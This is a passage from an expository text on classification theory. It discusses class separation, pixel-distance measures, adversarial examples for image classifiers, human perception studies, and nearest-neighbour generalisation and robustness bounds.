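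From the theorem and the measured distances, Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier for these data sets can have both high clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs classified correctly, and high robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under every allowed perturbation. Ordinary training does not find such a classifier. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.8 per cent but classified no images correctly under attack. To show that networks can represent one that does both, they trained standard networks on the test images as well. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the images correctly under attack. This shows that a network can fit the images and their surroundings, but it is not evidence about new images, because the networks had seen the test set.

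The construction has a similar limitation, because it uses the distance to the whole class, which nobody knows. With only the six beans, the same formula gives a nearest-neighbour classifier that tolerates any change shorter than 2.24 to a bean in the sample. But a change of only 0.47 can make it classify an unseen off bean at (4, 4) as specialty, even though the two square class regions are far enough apart for a classifier to tolerate any change shorter than 1.41.

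### From samples to whole classes

The smallest distance in a sample can only stay the same or fall as the sample grows. In the coffee example, r was 2.24 for the six beans, and adding the seventh lowered it to 1.41, the true value for the class regions. With two features, a moderate sample is enough to include points near the closest corners of the regions, but with thousands of features a sample may never include such points.

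The value of r is easy to calculate for the noise images of Li and colleagues. In the darkest class, every pixel takes a random level from 0 to 23, and in the next class a random level from 24 to 47. An image with every pixel at 23 and one with every pixel at 24 belong to different classes but differ by only one level at each pixel, so r can be at most half a level. If one image of 10,000 pixels is drawn at random from each class, there will almost certainly be a pixel where one image is at 0 and the other at 47. Estimating r from such samples would therefore give 23.5 levels, 47 times the true value.

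L∞ distances are especially prone to being large for reasons that can have nothing to do with class, because L∞ is the largest of many differences. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If we fill two such images with uniform random noise between 0 and 1, their L∞ distance is typically about 0.98, although the average difference in a single value is one third.

As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and repeated the measurements. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distances fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 from test to training images, both still above the 2ε value of 0.062. MNIST also passed with random labels. By the theorem, a robust classifier therefore exists for the samples in these two data sets even when the labels are meaningless. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet failed the control, the latter because it contains duplicate images.

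The smallest distance between training images with different labels is larger with the true labels than with random ones. It rises from 0.231 to 0.737 in MNIST and from 0.125 to 0.212 in CIFAR-10, so the closest pairs tend to share a class. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label barely changes, from 0.476 with random labels to 0.479 with the true ones.

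Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions and their measurements concern samples. They argue that any images where the classes come close must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. This is a fair argument about ordinary new images, but we cannot infer from it how close the class regions come. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.22 of a training image from another class, so if future images come from the same source, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of them will be that close.

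The closest pair of different digits in the MNIST training set is 0.737 apart in L∞ distance, but people can make closer pairs by deliberately altering images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits to turn them into different digits, and counted a success when more than 70 per cent of human judges agreed on a new label. With L∞ changes of up to 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21 per cent of the digits and editing by hand on 26 per cent. At 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 per cent.

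If a class region contains every image that people would read as that digit, the r estimated from the sample is much too large. A classifier that never changed its answer within 0.369 of a training digit, as the theorem allows, would misread some of these altered images. Tramèr and colleagues found this error in a real model proven to classify 87 per cent of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the human judges on only 12 per cent of the hand-edited images.

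Nobody wrote these digits, so a distribution of scanned handwriting may not include them, and r-separation could hold for the distribution but not for the class regions. The examples also don't rule out separation at the smaller ε of 0.1, since pairs 0.3 apart still allow an r of 0.15. The margin is smaller for CIFAR-10. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that after an attack of at most 8/255, or 0.031, the original label no longer fitted about 10 per cent of images. These images need not look like members of another class, but the edge of their original class region must be much nearer than the distance of 0.212 between samples suggests.

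### Separated classes whose members are not neighbours

Separation requires a minimum distance between classes but does not limit how far apart members of the same class can be. In the odd and even strings of eight digits, every string's nearest neighbours are in the other class. The two classes are still r-separated with r = ½, because strings from different classes differ in at least one digit, so the theorem gives a robust classifier for them.

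CIFAR-10 is a less extreme case. In *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, Grover and colleagues (2019) classified each test image by a vote among the training images nearest to it in raw pixels. They tried one, three, five and nine neighbours and reported the best accuracy, which was 97.2 per cent for MNIST but only 35.4 per cent for CIFAR-10. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 per cent, and their convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, reached 95.1 per cent.

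In the sample, images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart under the L∞ norm, yet an image's nearest neighbours often come from other classes because most members of its own class are even further away. Nearest-neighbour methods usually use Euclidean (L2) distance, but the difference in norms does not explain this, because the L2 distance between two images is never smaller than their L∞ distance. The classes are therefore at least 0.212 apart under L2 as well.

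Classes can also be compact without being separated. Suppose the graders call a bean specialty if its size and smoothness add up to more than 10, and off otherwise. Both classes are convex, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with a large sample grades almost every bean correctly. But the classes meet along the diagonal, so r is zero. If the beans are spread evenly over the sheet, about 2.8 per cent lie within 0.1 of that line, and a change of 0.1 or less can alter their true grade.

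A different representation can bring members of the same class closer together. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, report that nearest-neighbour voting on CIFAR-10 reaches 91.1 per cent accuracy when it uses features from a trained network instead of pixels. But good separation among those features does not guarantee robustness to changes in the pixels. *CÆNL* (2026) constructs two classes of two examples each and a family of networks that all compute the same features for these four examples. Every network in the family therefore has the same scatter within and between classes, and each classifies the unchanged examples perfectly. Yet for any size of change, however small, some network in the family misclassifies all four examples when they are changed by less than that amount.

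## Distance measures, and whether nearby inputs share a class

Niemann's sixth postulate, that patterns are similar if their features differ only slightly, doesn't specify how to measure the difference. Researchers studying adversarial perturbations mostly use an Lp norm on raw pixels, which is easy to compute and convenient for proofs, and assume that a change with a small enough norm doesn't change the true class. This pixel version of the postulate can fail in two ways. Images that people can hardly tell apart may be far apart under the norm, and images that people put in different classes may be close.

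### The length of a change to a photograph

Many image classifiers take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each picture has 150,528 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker moves every value up or down by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. The L∞ size of this change is 0.031, and its Euclidean (L2) length is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 388\times 0.0314\approx 12.2.$$

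The square of 12.2 is about 148, so switching 148 values from 0 to 1 gives a change of the same length. At three values per pixel, that is enough to turn a black square seven pixels wide white. The first change is hard to see, while the second leaves an obvious white spot.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives about 130 as the typical distance between two pictures of this size from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The maximum is 388, the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. These lengths also depend on the size of the picture. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, about the same as turning a single pixel from black to white.

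Small movements can produce much larger distances. In a picture of this size, sliding the one-pixel stripes sideways would produce the maximum distance, 388 units. Such fine stripes are an extreme case, but shifting the edge in a half-black, half-white picture by one pixel still produces a distance of 25.9 units.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | L2 | L∞ | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
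| Every value by 8/255 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 150,528 |
| A black 7 × 7 square turns white | 12.1 | 1 | 147 |
| One black-and-white edge shifts by a pixel | 25.9 | 1 | 672 |
| One-pixel stripes shift by a pixel | 388 | 1 | 150,528 |

An Lp norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other picture. A pattern that has only moved therefore counts as a different pattern, and the sharper its edges, the greater the distance between the two pictures.

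### The ugly duckling theorem

Pixel norms match human judgement badly, but counting the properties two things have in common does not give a neutral alternative. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that this count is the same for any two distinct things. The earlier version used two yes-or-no properties to describe four kinds of object, but three objects are enough to see why the counts are equal. Blumson quotes this smaller case from the philosopher Nelson Goodman in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

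Take two yellow ducklings, A and B, and a grey cygnet, C. Duckling A hatched first. A predicate is anything we can truly or falsely assert of each bird, and two predicates that are true of exactly the same birds count as one. Each of the three birds can be in or out, so there are 2³ = 8 predicates:

| Predicate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatched first | Yes | No | No |
| Yellow, but did not hatch first | No | Yes | No |
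| Grey | No | No | Yes |
| Yellow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hatched first or is grey | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did not hatch first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a bird | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hatched first and is grey | No | No | No |

The two ducklings share two predicates, "yellow" and "is a bird". Duckling A and the cygnet also share two, "hatched first or is grey" and "is a bird". Duckling B and the cygnet share two as well. For every pair, six predicates are true of at least one bird and two are true of both, so the resemblance is one third.

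Adding more birds would not change the result. For any pair among n distinguishable objects, a predicate can be true of both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each case contains 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate can be either true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects, so the resemblance is still one third.

An obvious objection is that "hatched first or is grey" is not a real property. Blumson considers several ways to exclude such artificial predicates and finds that many fail. Removing predicates that are true of nothing leaves every resemblance at one third. If we keep only the most specific predicates, here those in the first three rows, no pair shares a predicate, so every resemblance drops to zero.

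Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates but give them different weights. If "yellow" counts ten times and everything else once, the resemblance between the ducklings rises to 11/15, while each duckling's resemblance to the cygnet falls to 2/15. But if "hatched first or is grey" counts ten times instead, duckling A resembles the cygnet far more than it resembles its sibling. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the first weighting. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Blumson contrasts Goodman, who thinks they express what matters to us, with David Lewis, who thinks some properties are objectively more natural than others.

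In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped the theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both cases depend on which predicates we treat as basic. The lesson for engineers, according to 37steps, is that someone has to know which features matter before comparing objects. A designer who tries to avoid choosing features by adding every logical combination of the original ones makes all objects equally different.

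An Lp norm on pixels avoids this tie because it already gives every pixel equal weight and gives no separate weight to combinations of pixels, such as those that make up a beak. We can test a weighting by checking whether near neighbours share a label. The nearest-neighbour results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed that pixel distance does well on centred handwritten digits and badly on small photographs.

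### Why distances converge in high dimensions

High dimensionality also threatens the postulate. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the nearest and farthest points in a data set become almost equally distant from a query point as the dimension grows. The most similar example is then barely more similar to the query than the least similar one.

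The reason is averaging. Suppose each of m coordinates is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The squared distance d² between two such points is a sum of m squared differences, each with a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The mean of the sum is m/6 and its variance 7m/180, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d^2)}{\big(\mathrm{E}[d^2]\big)^2}=\frac{7m/180}{m^2/36}=\frac{1.4}{m}.$$

This relative variance shrinks to zero as m grows, and Beyer and colleagues proved that whenever this happens, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. For noise pictures with 150,528 values, the typical distance between two pictures is 158.4. Among a million of them, the nearest to a new noise picture would be about 157.3 away and the farthest about 159.5.

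The effect appears even in low dimensions. Beyer and colleagues generated a million random points and divided the distance from a query to its farthest point by the distance to its nearest, averaging this ratio over a thousand queries. In one dimension the ratio was roughly ten million. In ten dimensions it was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in 20 it was only four.

*What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that it is the relative gap between the farthest and the nearest distance that shrinks. The absolute gap need not approach zero. In the noise example, it stays at about two units in high dimensions, while the typical distance keeps growing.

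Independent coordinates are a poor model of photographs, though, and the theorem has exceptions. When Beyer and colleagues placed their points on a flat plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the ratio behaved as it does in one or two dimensions. Clustered data is another exception if the query falls inside a cluster. That cluster is then clearly the nearest, although the choice of a nearest point within it may mean little. If the query falls outside every cluster, all the clusters are about equally far away and the original problem returns.

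Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse. With a large enough sample, if the relative variance does not go to zero, the distances stay spread out. They then examined data in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates at once. In the simplest case, each coordinate is

$$x_i = a_i y + \delta_i,$$

where y is a factor common to all coordinates, such as the overall brightness of a scene, aᵢ is its effect on coordinate i, and δᵢ is independent noise. Averaging cancels the noise but not the common factor. If y is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and every aᵢ is 1, the relative variance of the squared distance from the origin settles at 0.8 without noise and at 0.26 with noise of variance 1, however many coordinates there are.

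The condition is that the contribution of the common factors grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Adding thousands of irrelevant measurements violates this condition. Having many hidden factors does not necessarily violate it, contrary to the common belief that only data with few underlying degrees of freedom are safe. Durrant and Kabán conclude that rich correlations among the coordinates matter more than the number of hidden factors.

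Photographs have such correlations, since a shadow or a change of lighting affects thousands of pixels together. Real image data can still show less contrast between near and far distances than one might expect. Beyer and colleagues tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15 per cent of queries, at least half the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest image.

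Distance convergence does not explain adversarial perturbations, because a perturbed photograph is not an independent draw from the data. It lies 12 units from its original and typically about 130 from other photographs, so its nearest neighbour is clearly the original. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the original in its sample would almost always give the altered copy the same label. Distance convergence makes it harder to find a good match for a new photograph. It is also distinct from concentration of measure, which concerns how much of the probability lies near a large set.

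### Distances built for the task

Measuring the effort of turning one object into another can improve on pixel norms. Sliding the stripes by one pixel is then a small change. Duin and Pękalska suggest assigning a new object to the class from which it can most easily be produced, and the permitted transformations can differ between classes. For instance, apples and pears could both start from a sphere but be formed by different deformations.

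Any such measure can replace the usual features. In a dissimilarity representation, the designer picks some example objects p₁, …, pₙ and describes every object x by its distances to them:

$$\big(d(x,p_1),\,d(x,p_2),\,\ldots,\,d(x,p_n)\big).$$

These n numbers are coordinates in a new feature space, where an ordinary classifier can work. A nearest-neighbour rule uses only the smallest distances. A classifier trained on the whole list can learn which distances matter, and Duin and Pękalska report that it can be more accurate. But two different objects may have the same distances to all the chosen examples, so classes can overlap again. The designer must also decide which transformations should add little to the distance. If rotation added nothing, a 6 and a 9 could be at distance zero.

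Learned perceptual distances use human judgements to decide how much each feature counts. In a typical procedure, people see a picture with two altered copies and choose the copy that looks closer to the original. Researchers then measure distances between the pictures using the internal features of a trained network, and adjust the weight of each feature until the distances agree with the human choices as often as possible. This estimates the weights that the ugly duckling theorem does not specify.

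Trained features brought images of the same class closer together for CIFAR-10, but tiny changes in the pixels may cause large changes in such features. Two pictures that look identical can then be far apart under the learned distance, so a measure that matches human judgments on ordinary distortions may still fail on adversarial ones.

A distance that perfectly matched human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Given such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs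 of different classes.

This definition is much stricter than Niemann's postulate. The exclusive-or pattern fails it under Euclidean distance because each class has two patches in opposite corners, even though points very close together in the pattern always share a class. The working rule that a small change preserves the class holds as long as every input has some distance, however small, within which the class stays the same. The important questions are how large that distance is and whether the changes used to attack classifiers stay within it.

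### Small changes that alter the true class

For any image, there is a smallest change that would lead people to assign it to another class. If a smaller change switches a classifier's answer, the classifier is too sensitive, and the change is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the changed image belongs to another class. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples.

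Their pictures of a goldfinch show why one radius cannot prevent both errors. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one that responds to every such change will react to the noise.

Any collection with small objects has this problem, because painting over a small object changes few pixels. The seven-pixel square from the calculation above could completely cover a distant bird, with an L2 distance of no more than 12.1. An L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out that edit, since no pixel can change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Somewhat larger L∞ limits can still allow changes of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a pattern of size 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like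 a shower curtain print. ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains.

The L∞ results of the human study on MNIST digits showed that the class regions come closer together than the sample suggests. The study also tested changes to a small number of pixels. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a digit of another class that matched it closely after small rotations, shifts and resizing. The program grouped the pixels where the two differed and copied only some of the groups into the test digit, using a generative network to select the result that looked most like a real digit of the new class.

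Forty judges then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. For 55 of the 100 altered digits, at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on a new label. The successful changes affected an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the new labels, because the judges were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

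Robust classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on these images. An undefended network agreed with the new human label on 80 per cent of the successful examples, but a classifier designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38 per cent. With L∞ changes, too, accuracy on the images that had changed class kept falling as networks were trained to resist larger changes. The model with a proven guarantee of robustness to changes up to 0.4 kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatically altered images, but matched the human judgement on only 63.

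Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial problem to explain why such a model does well on ordinary test digits. One feature, which is either −0.5 or 0.5, defines the class. A second feature, either −1 or 1, has almost nothing to do with the class in general but nearly always agrees with it in the cleaned-up data set. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on the data and withstands any change of up to 0.99 in each coordinate. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 changes the true class, and the classifier misses it.

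MNIST has features of this kind because its digits are centred and straightened. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 do not destroy the clue. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

These experiments refute the claim that a small-norm change never alters the class. They are weaker evidence about photographs, because the successful changes to digits were large by the standards of attacks on photographs. An L∞ change of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the 8/255 typical of those attacks.

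### Moving human categories

Gaziv and colleagues tested people on photographs from nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab, and used neural networks to design changes to the images. A program repeatedly adjusted all of a photograph's 150,528 pixel values in the direction that most reduced a network's confidence in the correct category, while keeping the total change within a fixed L2 length. In a second version, the program adjusted the values to increase the network's confidence in a chosen wrong category.

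The networks had the same architecture but different training. One had ordinary training on photographs. The others had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. The alterations had a maximum L2 size of 1, 3 or 10.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine labelled buttons. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often people pressed a button at random and correct the results for it.

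Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a length of 30. At that length, changes designed with the network trained on changes of up to 3 led people to stop naming the original animal in about 90 per cent of answers. When the program targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no effect. People also still recognise the animal after random changes of this length, so the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size.

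A length of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, but still equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness steps. People were less sensitive than the networks, needing about twice as large a change as a separately trained network of the same kind to be disrupted at the same rate.

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short viewing time is unlikely to explain the result. The limited choice of answers is a more serious problem. Participants could not answer "a dog with something odd about it", so a new answer does not prove that the picture had become a good picture of a frog. It does show that the picture was no longer a clear example of its original class, which undermines the assumption that its true class had stayed the same.

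Within 30 units of the same photograph, there are pictures that an ordinary network misclassifies even though people still see the original animal. There are also pictures in which most people see a different animal, so a classifier that kept the original label would disagree with them. No rule based on L2 length alone can separate these two kinds of pictures.

Shorter changes are less likely to alter the category people see. With the most effective network, people began to choose the intended category more than 10 per cent of the time at a length of about 9. This is less than the 12.2 units of the 8/255 example, although an L2 limit lets a change concentrate on part of the picture more than an L∞ limit of 8/255 does. Researchers commonly use an L2 limit of 3 for adversarial training on ImageNet, which is well below 9. It allows only nine values, or three pixels, to go from black to white,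 which is too little to hide or replace most objects.

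## How compactness and separation support generalisation

If members of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart, any class member closer than that to a labelled example belongs to the same class as the example. With enough examples, nearly every input likely to occur is that close to one. This is the classical explanation of generalisation, a classifier's ability to classify new inputs correctly. A short proof makes this explanation exact for the nearest-neighbour rule.

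### A proof for the nearest-neighbour rule

The proof has three premises:

- Sampling: the training examples and the test points are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Separation: the classes are r-separated, so points of different classes are at least 2r apart.
- Covering: N cells, each with a diameter below 2r, cover the class regions.

The diameter of a cell is the greatest distance between any two of its points. The sampling premise is a strict form of Niemann's representative sample, and the covering premise replaces "reasonably compact" with a number. The cells need not form one connected region, so a class can consist of several scattered clusters. Separation implies that two class members less than 2r apart share a class, so the postulate that a small difference preserves the class is not listed as a separate premise.

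Suppose a test point x falls in a cell that also holds a training example z. Then x and z are less than 2r apart. The training example nearest to x may lie in another cell, but it is at least as close to x as z is, so it is also less than 2r away. By separation, it belongs to the same class as x, so the rule labels x correctly. The rule can therefore make a mistake only when the test point's cell holds no training example.

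How often does that happen? Take a cell with probability p and a training sample of m examples. The chance that the test point lands in this cell and all m examples miss it is

$$p(1-p)^m \le p\,e^{-pm} \le \frac{1}{em},$$

where e is about 2.718. The last step holds because the middle expression is largest when p = 1/m. A much likelier cell almost certainly holds an example, and a much less likely one rarely receives a test point. Adding up the N cells gives

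$$\text{expected error} \le \frac{N}{em}.$$

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this inequality for the probability mass that a random sample misses. It holds for any sets and any distribution.

With 100 cells and 10,000 training examples, the expected error is at most 0.37 per cent. This bound covers even the least favourable distribution, in which 99 of the cells have a probability of about 1/10,000 each and the last cell has the rest. If the 100 cells are equally likely, the chance that a test point's cell contains no training examples is less than 10⁻⁴³.

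The coffee beans need even fewer cells. The two square class regions have an r of 1.41, so the cells must have a diameter below 2.83. Cutting each region into nine smaller squares gives 18 cells with a diameter of 1.89, so N is 18. A sample of 1,000 graded beans then guarantees an expected error below 0.7 per cent. The classifier doesn't need r, N or the positions of the cells, which are used only in the proof.

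### How the number of cells grows

The covering premise always holds for some N if the feature space is bounded and has finitely many coordinates. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states the general fact that a compact space has a finite covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover it. But a finite N can still be far too large to be useful.

Dividing the range of each feature into ten intervals gives 10² cells for two features and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Even with larger cells, there are far more cells than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The closest of these images that show different digits are 0.737 apart under L∞. If that were the true distance between the class regions, two intervals per pixel would be enough to keep the classes in separate cells, but this would still give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

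Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a grid of points in a unit cube to prove that a cleverer learning rule can't avoid the problem in general. With ten points along each side, neighbouring points are 1/9 apart, so the two classes are separated by at least 1/9 even if a coin toss decides each point's label. A learner that sees at most half of the points learns nothing about the labels of the rest. It gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected error is at least a quarter. In 784 dimensions, half of the points means 5 × 10⁷⁸³ examples. Separation inside a bounded space is therefore not enough for learning from a realistic sample.

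The argument can still work because the cells need to cover only the class regions, which may occupy very little of the space. Each of the two interleaved spirals is a curve about 76 units long. Cutting each one into 80 pieces gives cells shorter than the gap between the spirals, so N is 160, and about 5,900 random examples bring the error bound down to 1 per cent. The spirals lie in a plane, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a point on either spiral can move only forwards or backwards along the curve.

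The same curves would need no more cells in a space of 784 dimensions. For a smooth k-dimensional surface, *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) gives the covering number as (C/ε)ᵏ, where ε is the radius of the covering balls and C is a constant that depends on the surface. The exponent is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of pixels. The table shows the effect if each direction of variation needs ten cells.

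| Intrinsic dimension | Cells | Error bound with 60,000 examples | Examples for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.06% | 3,700 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 37,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6% | 370,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 61% | 3.7 million |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | None | 3.7 × 10⁷⁸⁵ |

This bound therefore explains generalisation only if the intrinsic dimension is very low or the cells are large. Handwriting varies in slant, stroke thickness, width and many other ways, and dividing each of these into ten intervals would soon produce more cells than any training set has examples.

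Some data have distances but no coordinates, such as strings compared by the number of edits needed to turn one into another. A common measure of intrinsic dimension for such data is the doubling dimension. It equals log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number of balls of half the radius that is always enough to cover a ball. On a line, two intervals of half the length cover any interval, so λ is 2 and the doubling dimension is 1.

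Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch, in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*, use this measure to get a guarantee from the sample alone, without knowing r or N. Their algorithm finds the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels, then goes through the sample and keeps an example only if it is at least that far from every example already kept. Each discarded example is therefore closer than that distance to a kept example, which must have the same label, so the kept examples still classify the whole sample correctly. The kept examples are also at least that far from each other, which limits their number when the doubling dimension is low.

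If 100 kept examples classify a sample of 10,000 correctly, the error on new inputs is below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is much weaker than the 0.37 per cent above, but it requires no assumption about the gap between the classes outside the sample. In the experiments, a version of the algorithm with further pruning kept only 4.8 per cent of 10,000 examples in a skin-detection data set, with almost no effect on test accuracy. For one pair of classes in a forest-cover data set, it kept 69 per cent of 2,000 examples. Real problems evidently differ a great deal in how many cells they need.

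### Robustness from the same premises

The cell argument also limits what an adversary can do. Suppose the training example nearest to a test point x is within δ of it, where δ is less than 2r. Then the nearest-neighbour rule classifies x correctly and keeps its answer under every perturbation smaller than

$$r-\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

To prove this, call the nearest training example z and let x′ be the altered input, at a distance ε from x. By separation, z has the same class as x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is at most δ + ε from z. Every training example of another class is at least 2r from x, so it is at least 2r − ε from x′. The example z is closer than all of these if

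$$\delta+\varepsilon < 2r-\varepsilon,$$

which is the same as ε < r − δ/2. The nearest neighbour of x′ may no longer be z, but it must belong to the same class.

We can check the formula on the six beans in the earlier sample. The unseen off bean at (4, 4) is 2 units from its nearest neighbours in the sample, and the class regions have an r of 1.41, so the rule should withstand any change smaller than 0.41. The smallest change that reaches the rule's decision boundary is 0.47.

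At a training example, δ is zero and the tolerance is r. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) gives this special case for a finite sample, where a nearest-neighbour classifier is constant around each training example within half the smallest distance between examples of different classes. The corollary extends the tolerance to test points, reduced by half the distance to the nearest example. As the sample fills the class regions, δ shrinks and the tolerance approaches r.

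The premises behind this generalisation bound therefore give robustness too. If the cells have a diameter of at most D, every test point in an occupied cell has a tolerance of at least r − D/2, and N/(em) bounds the share of test points that are misclassified or have a smaller tolerance. When the cells are just under 2r across, the guaranteed tolerance is close to zero. Halving their diameter raises it to r/2 but multiplies the number of cells by about 2ᵏ, where k is the intrinsic dimension. In the example with 100 cells in the plane, halving the diameter gives 400 cells, and the same 10,000 examples then give an expected robust accuracy of at least 98.5 per cent against every perturbation smaller than r/2.

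The guarantee holds even if an adversary moves a point outside its class region, such as from one of the spirals into the empty space beside it, where no training or test point ever lies. This is because the nearest-neighbour rule labels empty space by its distance to the examples. The corollary does not apply to classifiers that label such space in some other way, even if they agree with the nearest-neighbour rule at every point of the spirals.

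### Overlapping classes and unusual distances

The cell argument assumes that some classifier makes no mistakes. The best-known theorem about the nearest-neighbour rule drops this assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit the first analysis of the rule to Cover and Hart, who showed in 1967 that, under mild conditions, its error approaches a limit of at most twice the Bayes error (the error of the best possible classifier) as the sample grows.

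The factor of two arises because the nearest-neighbour rule copies a label that is itself uncertain. At the point (7, 8), where one bean in ten is mouldy, the best classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In a large sample, the nearest neighbour of a new bean lies almost at the same point, so it too has a one in ten chance of being mouldy. The rule makes a mistake when exactly one of the two beans is mouldy, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. A majority vote among many neighbours brings the error rate closer to 10 per cent. If the classes do not overlap, the Bayes error is zero and so is the limit.

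A limit gives no indication of how many examples are enough. For features between 0 and 1 in d dimensions, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove

$$\text{expected error} \le 2\times\text{Bayes error} + 4c\sqrt{d}\;m^{-1/(d+1)},$$

where c is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the probability of a class can change from place to place. If the classes are r-separated, the probability goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of at least 2r, so c can be 1/(2r).

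Halving the last term takes 2^(d+1) times as many examples, or eight times as many in the plane, whereas halving the cell bound takes only twice as many. The cell bound needs fewer because it uses the gap between the classes, while this theorem has to allow for classes that shade into each other. In *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer find the same improvement for general distances. When perfect classification is possible, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m once the sample exceeds a critical size, which grows exponentially with the doubling dimension.

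Mathematicians have also studied which distances make the nearest-neighbour rule universally consistent, meaning that its error approaches the Bayes error as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. Here the rule takes a vote among k neighbours, where k grows but becomes an ever smaller share of the sample. Pestov (2026), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, finished answering this question for complete separable metric spaces, a broad family that includes every Euclidean space.

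Voting among neighbours is universally consistent in a space if and only if, for almost every point, the share of a class inside a ball around the point approaches the probability of the class at that point as the ball shrinks. This condition is a very weak form of the postulate that similar patterns belong together. Pestov shows that Cover and Hart's factor of two always holds in exactly the same spaces.

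An equivalent condition limits how many points can share the same nearest neighbour. In the plane, leaving ties aside, at most five points of a sample can do so. The corners of a regular pentagon, for example, all have its centre as their nearest neighbour. With six points, two would be at most 60 degrees apart as seen from the shared neighbour, and the farther of those two would be at least as close to the other as to the shared neighbour. The Nagata dimension uses this kind of limit to define a measure of dimension for any metric space. Without such a limit, one example can determine the labels of a great many points from the other class.

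Pestov finds that nearest-neighbour voting can fail to be universally consistent even on the real line. The example replaces the ordinary distance with another metric under which the same sequences converge to the same limits. Preserving limits is therefore not enough to make a metric suitable for comparing neighbours.

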